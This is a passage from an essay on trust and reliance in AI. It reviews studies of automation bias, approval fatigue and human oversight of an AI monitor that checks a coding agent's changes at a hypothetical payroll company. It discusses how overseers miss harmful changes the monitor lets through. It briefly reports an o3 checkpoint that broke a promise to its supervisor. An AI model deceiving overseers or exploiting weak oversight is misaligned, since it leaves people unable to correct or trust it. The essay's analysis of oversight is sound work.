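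Raees and Papangelis found that a few interventions helped people rely on AI more appropriately, such as getting a second opinion or using an interface that makes people think before they accept an answer. Explanations that cited similar examples or the features behind a result generally made no difference. This suggests that the written explanation a monitor attaches to each flag may not help much either. However, 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, so an experienced engineer might use explanations better.

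### When people rely on what they don't trust

Students sometimes rely on AI without trusting it much. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for over an hour each while the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and had taught it before. They distrusted AI because it makes things up and is weak at mathematics. But they avoided the teaching assistants for fear of looking foolish or being a nuisance. They used AI instead because it was private and, as one said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

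Eight interviews can't show how common this pattern is, and the students' habits were self-reported, not observed. But the explanation is plausible, and the students resemble Baier's shoppers, who kept buying food at the local shop after the poisonings because there was nowhere else to buy it. The explanation could also apply in an office, where an engineer might ask the coding agent about a strange tax rule because she doesn't want to interrupt a senior colleague for the third time that day. Making the agent more accurate or making her more suspicious of it would not change this habit.

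Experiments on moral advice show a similar gap with larger samples. In the first of three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models changed their minds about everyday dilemmas just as much. In another, participants talked to a real model, and neither its past performance nor their rating of its trustworthiness affected how much it persuaded them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

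*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people even when it gave no reasons. Landes and colleagues likewise found that giving good reasons persuaded people no more than giving none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. They conclude that people consider each response separately and accept it if it seems good enough. If the engineer treats flags this way, a year of careful records about the monitor may have little influence on how she handles the next flag. But people can't check answers to moral dilemmas, and they may attend more to a system's record when they can see who turned out to be right.

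People can also rate an AI as more trustworthy than a human without being more influenced by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

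This test is weaker than it seems because the chatbot and the human advisers both suggested about £36 on average when they suggested an amount, so someone who followed every suggestion would have given much the same either way. The chatbot endorsed what people already meant to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who saw their adviser as more agreeable also saw it as less manipulative. A coding agent that praises an engineer's plans may therefore earn a high rating for reasons unrelated to its code.

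In a global survey of 48,340 people that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, almost half said they were willing to trust AI. Everett and colleagues point out that people were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI in human resources. We therefore learn little from asking whether people trust AI in general, just as the engineer can't say whether she trusts the agent without knowing the task. People also use systems they distrust, so a company can't infer from widespread use that the public trusts AI, or from public trust that people use it well.

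People also say they would hold back as an AI gains more control. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for various hypothetical tasks. People chose to use none of them 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. They faced no deadline or pile of unread work, either of which might end the engineer's caution.

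### Why feedback matters

We might expect the engineer to learn from experience how far to rely on the monitor. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 students answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

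In the final conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. Students whose chatbot had always been right adopted its answer 95% of the time, and those whose chatbot had been right half the time did so 80% of the time. Students whose chatbot had been wrong all four times still adopted its answer 61% of the time, even though they knew it was unreliable and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. This rate was probably so high partly because each student had been very unsure about the last question. Jones and colleagues estimate that people would switch answers on such questions by chance about 40% of the time.

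Across the four experiments, people who learned the correct answers came to follow a helpful model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than build up gradually as a model performed well.

The changes that the payroll company's engineer reads show her the monitor's false alarms but seldom its misses. She therefore gets little feedback on the verdicts she relies on most, much like the participants who never learned the answers.

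Her weekly sample adds little, since it would turn up a missed change only about twice a year. The company could give her more practice by planting faults that the monitor is known to miss. It would have to tell her afterwards which faults it had planted, so that she didn't conclude that the monitor was getting worse.

The experiments don't establish how an expert would behave. The students in the first experiment had no special knowledge of the questions, and their initial answers were right about half the time, as if they had guessed. An engineer knows her company's code much better than the students knew the material. But she resembles them when the agent writes in an unfamiliar programming language, or when she no longer reads enough of the code to know it well.

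### How oversight wears down the overseer

Experiments on *automation bias* long predate today's AI. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform simulated flight tasks with or without an automated aid. Everett and colleagues report that people with the aid made more errors of omission (missing a problem because the aid didn't mention it) and more errors of commission (acting on a wrong recommendation). The engineer makes an error of commission if she rejects a sound change because the monitor flagged it. Errors of omission are a greater danger for her, because the company has arranged for her to review only what the monitor flags.

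Everett and colleagues suggest that people with an aid feel less accountable, and they cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for decisions in a simulated drone strike when AI assisted them. That may be part of the explanation, but the people in the flight tasks might also have been paying less attention to their instruments. The company can make the engineer answerable for unflagged changes if she feels less responsible for them, but if the problem is her attention, this would only give her more to be blamed for.

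Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the work of oversight makes people worse at it. Coding agents produce plans, reasoning and changes faster than anyone can read them, and often ask for permission to continue. After approving dozens of requests, users stop paying close attention, which is known as *approval fatigue*. Experienced developers have also been found to take shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

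The overseer's skills may fade over time. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an *irony of automation*: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that, because developers train models on human feedback, careless approvals could train future agents to do careless work.

The payroll company's monitor partly addresses approval fatigue, since the engineer reads only a few changes a day, but it creates a milder form of the same problem. If 2% of changes are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, about 73% of its flags are false alarms. An engineer who approved every flagged change without reading it would usually be right. On most days, careful reading would seem like a waste of time, although on those figures she would approve three or four harmful changes a day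 that then go live.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, not an experiment, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' accounts of their own work. Its evidence that people tire and take shortcuts is stronger than its evidence that overseeing coding agents erodes engineers' skills over several years. Its remedies are easy enough to be worth trying whether or not that erosion occurs. Developers could make agents pause only at important decisions, so that people have fewer requests to approve and more reason to think about each. Companies could rotate reviewers, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the work they oversee.

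An easier remedy is to warn people that AI makes mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 people either the usual one-line disclaimer or a more detailed account of the risks of using language models for health information. The detailed account lowered trust by about 0.45 standard deviations, but did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a model. Confidence rose among those who already knew more about AI and fell among those who don't much enjoy analytical thinking. The experiment didn't test whether people made better decisions, but it suggests that telling the engineer the monitor can make mistakes would lower her trust in all 190 silences without helping her find the one that matters.

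#### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override, reverse or disregard them. They must also stay alert to automation bias. This reasonably describes what the engineer's job should involve, whether or not the law would count the payroll company's systems as high-risk.

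The experiments suggest that some of these requirements are much easier to meet than others. A company can give the engineer a button that stops a release, and she can learn to read a suspicion score. Staying alert to automation bias is harder, because knowing that a system is unreliable is not enough. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues knew the chatbot was unreliable, and most of them followed it anyway. The engineer also can't override a verdict she never sees, and the monitor raises no alert for most changes.

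Gaube and colleagues describe *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails, as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Even handover requires the person to know the situation well enough to take over safely. If the agent broke the pay calculation the night before payday, an engineer who had read ten changes a day for a year might not know the code well enough to repair it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but contain little on whether anyone could realistically do it. The company can test whether the engineer could take over, for example by switching off the agent for a day and asking the engineer to fix a fault.

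A company could satisfy the wording of such a rule by appointing an overseer and giving her the right controls. To meet the rule's purpose, the company would have to measure how often she catches harmful changes under ordinary working conditions, including at the end of a long week.

### Whether people treat AI as something they can trust

People who rely on AI may also think of it as more than a tool. In a separate 2026 study, Landes, Claessens and Everett asked participants whether various sentences made sense and sounded natural. Everett and colleagues report that participants thought "I trust the AI" sounded natural but rejected similar sentences about the moon and the number five.

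Hardly anything is more dependable than the moon, and a skipper who sails at high water relies on it every day. If people used "trust" merely to mean "rely on", they should have accepted the sentence about the moon. Ordinary speakers therefore seem to share the philosophers' view that trust involves something further, but they don't agree with Ryan or Hatherley that AI lacks it.

It is less clear what people think AI has. They may think it has intentions, and the study suggests that people see AI as capable of good ones. In that case they agree with Ryan that trust requires an agent, and disagree only about whether AI is one. Or they may think, as Simion and Kelp's account implies, that we can trust anything with a function, which an AI system has and the moon does not. Asking people about a climbing rope or a smoke alarm would help separate these explanations, because both have functions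 but not intentions.

Other research distinguishes *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. People who report moral trust treat a system as if it had moral qualities, whether or not it does. Everett and colleagues describe a study of 20 AI systems in which both kinds of trust correlated with overall trust, but performance mattered more for Google Maps and morality mattered more for autonomous killer drones. The monitor is probably more like Google Maps. The coding agent, which acts on its own and can harm people, may be somewhere in between.

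Answers to such questionnaires need careful reading because people can use moral words loosely. Someone who agrees that a system "has integrity" may mean that it has principles, or only that it works consistently. Respondents might also never have used the word if the questionnaire hadn't included it.

How people think of a system may also affect whom they feel let down by. Research described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, suggests that people's trust is mostly about the AI itself when it seems to have a lot of agency, and depends more on its designer when it seems to have little. The researchers also argue that people are more reluctant to trust because they dislike being betrayed. A lifelike AI could therefore gain trust by seeming to mean well and lose it by seeming able to betray.

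If this is right, the engineer might blame the supplier when the monitor, which only returns a score, misses a leak. But if the chatty coding agent failed, she might feel let down by the agent itself, even if the same supplier made both. Someone who feels betrayed may abandon a tool that is still worth using. Such feelings would also be evidence against the claim that nobody feels betrayed by a machine.

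Experiments can show what people mean by "trust" and what they believe about AI, but not that those beliefs are true. So no experiment can show that such feelings are fitting, which is what Baier's test requires.

There is some evidence that people are poor judges of the qualities that moral trust concerns. Jones and colleagues asked their students whether the chatbot's errors were accidental or someone had instructed it to mislead them. Students with the always-wrong chatbot rated the two explanations almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had told it to argue for wrong answers. The students noticed the errors but couldn't tell what caused them. An engineer who found a harmful change in her sample would face the same question about the coding agent, and her impression of its sincerity would be a poor guide.

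## Whether the word "trust" should apply to systems without agency

In a study that Everett and colleagues describe, people found it natural to say "I trust the AI." Ryan thinks that anyone who says this is making a mistake. The study can't settle the matter, because it shows how people use the word, not how they ought to use it. The philosophers' definitions don't settle it either, because they disagree. By some of them, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, and by others they never did. Learning more about the neighbours wouldn't show which definition is right.

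### Trust as a concept to choose

Viehoff treats the question as one of *conceptual engineering*, in which philosophers ask which concept people should have as well as which one they have now. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Pluto hadn't changed, but the new definition fitted better with their theories of how planets form. People have a similar choice about "trust", since they can use "reliance" for whatever they exclude. The choice is becoming more pressing because people now speak of trusting many new kinds of things, and companies that sell AI may gain if buyers think of it as trustworthy.

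Viehoff compares two concepts of trust. On the agent-only concept, people can trust only beings with attributes like goodwill or commitments. The wider concept also covers systems and objects. Viehoff uses four tests that most theorists of trust already accept.

| Test | How the agent-only concept meets it | How the wider concept meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Separating trust from reliance | People who trust also expect goodwill, responsiveness or a kept commitment | People who trust also stop monitoring or questioning |
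| Explaining what people do | People often cooperate because others are counting on them | People can plan and do more when they stop checking |
| Tracking emotional responses | A broken commitment can be a betrayal | A sudden failure can shock someone who had stopped questioning |
| Accounting for distrust | People decline to rely on someone to meet a commitment | People keep questioning whether something will perform |

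Viehoff judges the agent-only and wider concepts of trust roughly equal, and this seems right about how well they separate trust from reliance. The engineer needs to ask two questions. With the agent-only concept, she can ask whom she might influence by letting them know that she depends on them. The answer includes the colleague who covers her reviews but not the monitor. With the wider concept, she can ask what she has stopped checking, and the answer may include both the colleague and the monitor.

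The agent-only concept of trust also helps to explain why the engineer's colleague did the reviews carefully, while the wider concept helps to explain how the engineer finds time for other work and why a leak might go on for ten weeks before she noticed. The wider concept also assumes less about whatever she trusts.

Emotional responses to breaches of trust seem to favour the agent-only concept, because only agents can betray people in the full sense. Viehoff replies that many breaches of trust between people aren't betrayals either. A lecturer who trusts a student to come to an online meeting is only annoyed when the student doesn't appear. Viehoff suggests that breaches of trust all involve surprise, a sudden reversal of what someone had reasonably expected. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert is surprised in this way, but so is the owner of a shelf that gives way under a vase,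 and most people would say that she merely relied on the shelf. If surprise is enough for a breach of trust, emotional responses don't help separate trust from reliance, so the agent-only concept does better on this test.

The wider concept accounts for distrust better. For Hawley, we distrust people when we think they have a commitment but decline to rely on them to meet it. If the monitor has no commitments, the engineer can't distrust it in this sense. On the wider concept, an engineer who has to use a poor monitor and keeps rechecking its verdicts distrusts it while relying on it. She may also trust it in some respects. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites research suggesting that trust and distrust of the same system can coexist, and adds that this may be typical of people who understand the system's limits.

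Viehoff concludes that the choice of concept wouldn't matter if everyone used the same one and knew which it was. The more serious arguments concern what happens when people mix the two concepts.

### The case for keeping the word for agents

People may call a system trustworthy in the wider sense and then draw conclusions that follow only in the narrower one. Viehoff describes such mismatches with Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people think they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which fits how they use a word. School employees may think that "parent" means a biological parent, but in practice use it for whoever mainly looks after a child. Similarly, an engineer may say that trusting the monitor just means not rereading its verdicts, but assume in practice that it is looking out for the staff.

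Ryan and Al both fear that wrongly applying the word "trust" to AI lets companies escape responsibility. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission wanted both the technology itself and the people and organisations behind it to be trustworthy. Ryan objects that calling AI trustworthy also gives people a false idea of what it can do. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain that those who market AI as trustworthy often also claim that its creators can't control it once it is released. A buyer who accepted both claims would have nobody to hold responsible.

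Systems that display emotion make the mistake easier. Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that people judge each other's trustworthiness partly from displays of emotion, which are a reliable sign in humans. People then apply the same rules of thumb to machines that display emotion, where they may not hold.

Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Some critics recommend, more generally, using the word "trust" only when it means more than reliance. If a supplier calls its monitor trustworthy and means only that it catches 90% of planted faults, the supplier should call it reliable and publish the figure. A defender of this rule can add that moral qualities wouldn't solve the engineer's main problem, which is telling the monitor's good verdicts from its bad ones. A monitor that cared about the staff could still misread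 a change. The engineer would get more help from a monitor that reported how often similar scores had proved right.

This is convincing for the monitor, because the company can test it on changes with known faults, but less so for the coding agent, which may receive work on which nobody has measured its performance.

Nicholas George Carroll accepts that future systems could have something like goodwill, but argues against building them. According to the summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, Carroll considers three forms of artificial goodwill: an absence of ill will, friendly feelings, and a readiness to treat someone's dependence as a reason to act. Any of these dispositions can occasionally fail. If an artificial nanny with friendly feelings became hostile, the parents would suffer a betrayal, which Carroll considers a deeper harm than a malfunction. A merely reliable nanny could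 only malfunction, as a bookshelf can. Carroll thinks people should avoid this additional vulnerability, since they can choose what they build.

Carroll's argument assumes that a system without goodwill can only malfunction. But the late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training, broke its promise to a supervisor, and the supervisor would hardly call that a malfunction. Developers who leave out goodwill may therefore get a system that deceives people anyway. Carroll gives a good reason to prefer simple components, such as the rule that blocks transfers from the salary database, wherever they can do the job, but a much weaker reason to leave goodwill out of an agent that will make plans and promises either way.

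### The case for a wider use

People who favour the wider concept can appeal to ordinary speech. Viehoff points out that we trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly, and worry about whether we can trust a phone's battery. Coliva holds that people can take the basic stance of trust towards objects and artefacts as well as towards other people and their own senses. But ordinary speech alone is weak support, because people also say that a laptop loves to crash during lectures without concluding that laptops have preferences.

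Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight, which challenges theories that rule out trust in objects. As Viehoff explains Tallant's view, people trust the ladder because they mistakenly credit it with features that only agents have. A fully informed speaker would talk of trusting it only as a metaphor.

Tallant is closer to Ryan than this may suggest. Ryan says AI can't be an object of trust, but also that people have "misplaced trust" in it, which they couldn't if such trust were impossible. Tallant's version is clearer. With it, if the engineer has come to think the monitor is looking out for her, the payroll company can say that she trusts the monitor and that she shouldn't.

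Viehoff's main argument for the wider concept of trust concerns distrust. Suppose an employee whose pay has been wrong twice says she distrusts the payroll agent. If only things with agency can be trusted or distrusted, she has made a category mistake, and the company could tell her that she only ever relied on it. But she can't easily stop relying on it without changing jobs. Viehoff thinks people in such positions need a way to express anger and distance, especially when large companies introduce technology that is hard to understand and whose aims may differ from those of its users. For Viehoff, this need probably matters more at present than the risk that talk of trust will make people gullible.

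The agent-only concept allows the employee to say that she distrusts the company, which can at least do something about the problem. But this would be unfair if the company had been careful and the supplier had released a bad update. The employee may not even know that the supplier exists. If she says that she distrusts the system, she can complain before she has worked out whose fault it is.

Viehoff admits that the effects of either concept are hard to predict. He cites 2020 work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, which found that people who think they can judge AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy are no more likely to hold those systems fully morally responsible. This is some evidence against Ryan's fear, but it is limited because people could excuse a developer without blaming the machine.

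Talk of trust may also create responsibilities. Viehoff thinks that it can make the designers of technology more responsible, much as parents lend a teenager the car in the hope of making the teenager more responsible. If the payroll company tells the supplier that it trusts the monitor with its staff's bank details, the supplier learns that the company expects more than a product that usually works. Telling the supplier that the company distrusts the monitor might have the same effect. Viehoff adds that using talk of trust in this way is appropriate only if the risk is tolerable and there is a sound account of how the message will affect design. A contract would be a better way for the company to set out its expectations, but most people who use AI products have to accept standard terms.

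The same argument is a reason not to define trust too thinly. If trusting the monitor meant only that the company had stopped checking it, the company wouldn't express any expectation by telling the supplier that it trusts the monitor. Viehoff therefore sees some advantage in a moderate account like Nickel's, in which people who trust a system also expect it to serve its purpose.

### Positions in between

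Nickel extends a single concept to machines, whereas Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, propose two. They reply to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". They first ask what the phrase is for. Only one of the seven requirements in the group's guidelines is technical robustness and safety, and the others include privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that we need a word for AI that is reliable and also meets ethical requirements.

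Zanotti and colleagues propose that trust in people and trust in AI are different concepts with a shared core. Both require reliability and something beyond it, and both offer a kind of guarantee to someone who is vulnerable. In their example, you climb a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted but has a moral obligation not to let you fall on purpose, which helps make the risk acceptable. With an AI system, the guarantee comes from things like fairness, transparency and human oversight. They reject a single concept for both cases because it might lose what is distinctive about each.

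The comparison is weakest on the guarantee. Jessie's obligation gives Jessie a reason to hold on, but a monitor's transparency doesn't give the monitor a reason to do anything, and the obligations belong to the people who built it. Some of the ethical requirements are also partly about reliability. Zanotti and colleagues mention programs for detecting skin cancer that perform worse on dark skin, and a hospital that measured error rates for each group of patients would count this as unreliability. But no error rate would show whether an underpaid worker can get a person to look at her case, so "reliable" doesn't cover all of the ethical requirements.

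Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, avoid the difficulty about the guarantee. They extend trust to artefacts by analogy, but treat trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental role. The payroll company would ask whether its whole arrangement of monitor, engineer, weekly sample and supplier deserves trust. This is a better question than whether the monitor deserves trust by itself. However, a network can't apologise for a leak or pay for it, so the company would still have to decide who is responsible for what.

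In *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, Donati (2024) holds that advanced AI systems probably belong somewhere between people and inanimate objects. Donati thinks most accounts on both sides neglect the moral dimension of depending on such systems. A driverless car that hits one pedestrian to avoid another has done something that a collapsing bookshelf can't do. A landmine can also kill, but Donati replies that, unlike an autonomous weapon, it doesn't assess the situation first. This difference is a good reason to check such weapons more carefully, but it doesn't show that they are more suitable objects of trust.

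Tacca (2025), in *Can AI systems be trusted?*, examines three frameworks that allow trust in AI. They fit everyday language, current policy discussions and how people deal with AI, but critics think they overlook the ethical core of trust. The standard view, which rules out trust in AI, preserves that core, but Tacca thinks it misrepresents how people use AI. Tacca leaves the problem open.

### What the engineer's instructions should say

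*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among leaders of institutes at George Washington University, traces the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to differences in worldview. It treats trust as a "boundary object", something that several groups share but interpret differently. The payroll company may find the same problem among its own staff. Suppose it is deciding which of these sentences to put in the engineer's instructions:

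- Trust the monitor.
- Rely on the monitor.
- The monitor's misses are the vendor's liability.

If the company writes "Trust the monitor", one engineer may take it as permission not to read unflagged changes. Another may take it to mean that the monitor cares about everything that matters to the staff, and stop worrying about wrong holiday pay, which nobody designed the monitor to catch. Someone else may drop the weekly sample, reasoning that people don't check what they trust.

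"Rely on the monitor" is better than "trust the monitor" because it doesn't suggest that the monitor has a character. But it doesn't specify what to rely on the monitor for, or what to do after an update. An engineer whose instructions use "rely" can still stop checking entirely. People using automated aids in flight simulators made errors of omission without needing to believe that the aids meant well, so changing the word doesn't prevent such errors.

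The sentence about liability determines who pays, if the contract supports it, but could make the company less careful. Suppose the vendor of the monitor that catches only 75% of harmful changes agrees to pay 80% of the losses from its misses. Over 10,000 changes, leaving the unflagged ones unread would lead to 2,000 hours of losses, of which the company would bear only 400. Reading them all would take 1,560 hours, entirely at the company's expense. The company would therefore save by not reading them, although reading them would cost less overall. The vendor, liable for the other 1,600 hours, would have a strong reason to improve the monitor or to require some checking in the contract. Dividing the losses this way would do little to help an employee whose bank details were already for sale.

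The company could replace all three sentences with something like this: "Let unflagged changes go live. The monitor looks for leaks and disabled tests but not for wrong pay. Read 20 unflagged changes a week, and 100 in the week after an update. Report any harmful change to the security lead." A separate document could list the losses that the vendor covers. Isaac, in *Navigating trust in transformative technologies*, recommends that everyone involved make their concepts explicit and not assume a shared understanding. Instructions like these can leave out the disputed concept altogether.

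Rewriting a claim without the word "trust" also helps to show what people disagree about. Nguyen and Ryan could agree that the monitor catches 90% of planted faults and feels nothing, that the engineer no longer thinks about its silence, and that the supplier must answer for a careless update. They might still disagree about whether to call her attitude trust, but the company wouldn't need to do anything differently. Other disagreements would remain even if nobody used the word. An engineer who wants to read 20 unflagged changes a week and a manager who wants her to read none disagree about what to check. Whether the coding agent has a stable concern for part-time workers is a question of evidence, and the answer affects how much of its work someone should read. Whether the vendor or the company should compensate the employees is a question of responsibility.

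The company could measure some effects of the word "trust". It could give two groups of engineers the same monitor and the same planted faults, tell one group to trust the monitor and the other to rely on it, and let both read as many unflagged changes as they liked. It could then compare how many faults each group found and whom they blamed for the ones they missed. If the groups behaved alike, Ryan's objections would have less force against using the word in engineers' instructions. The experiment wouldn't show what members of the public assume when a company advertises trustworthy AI, since they usually have no way to check the system.
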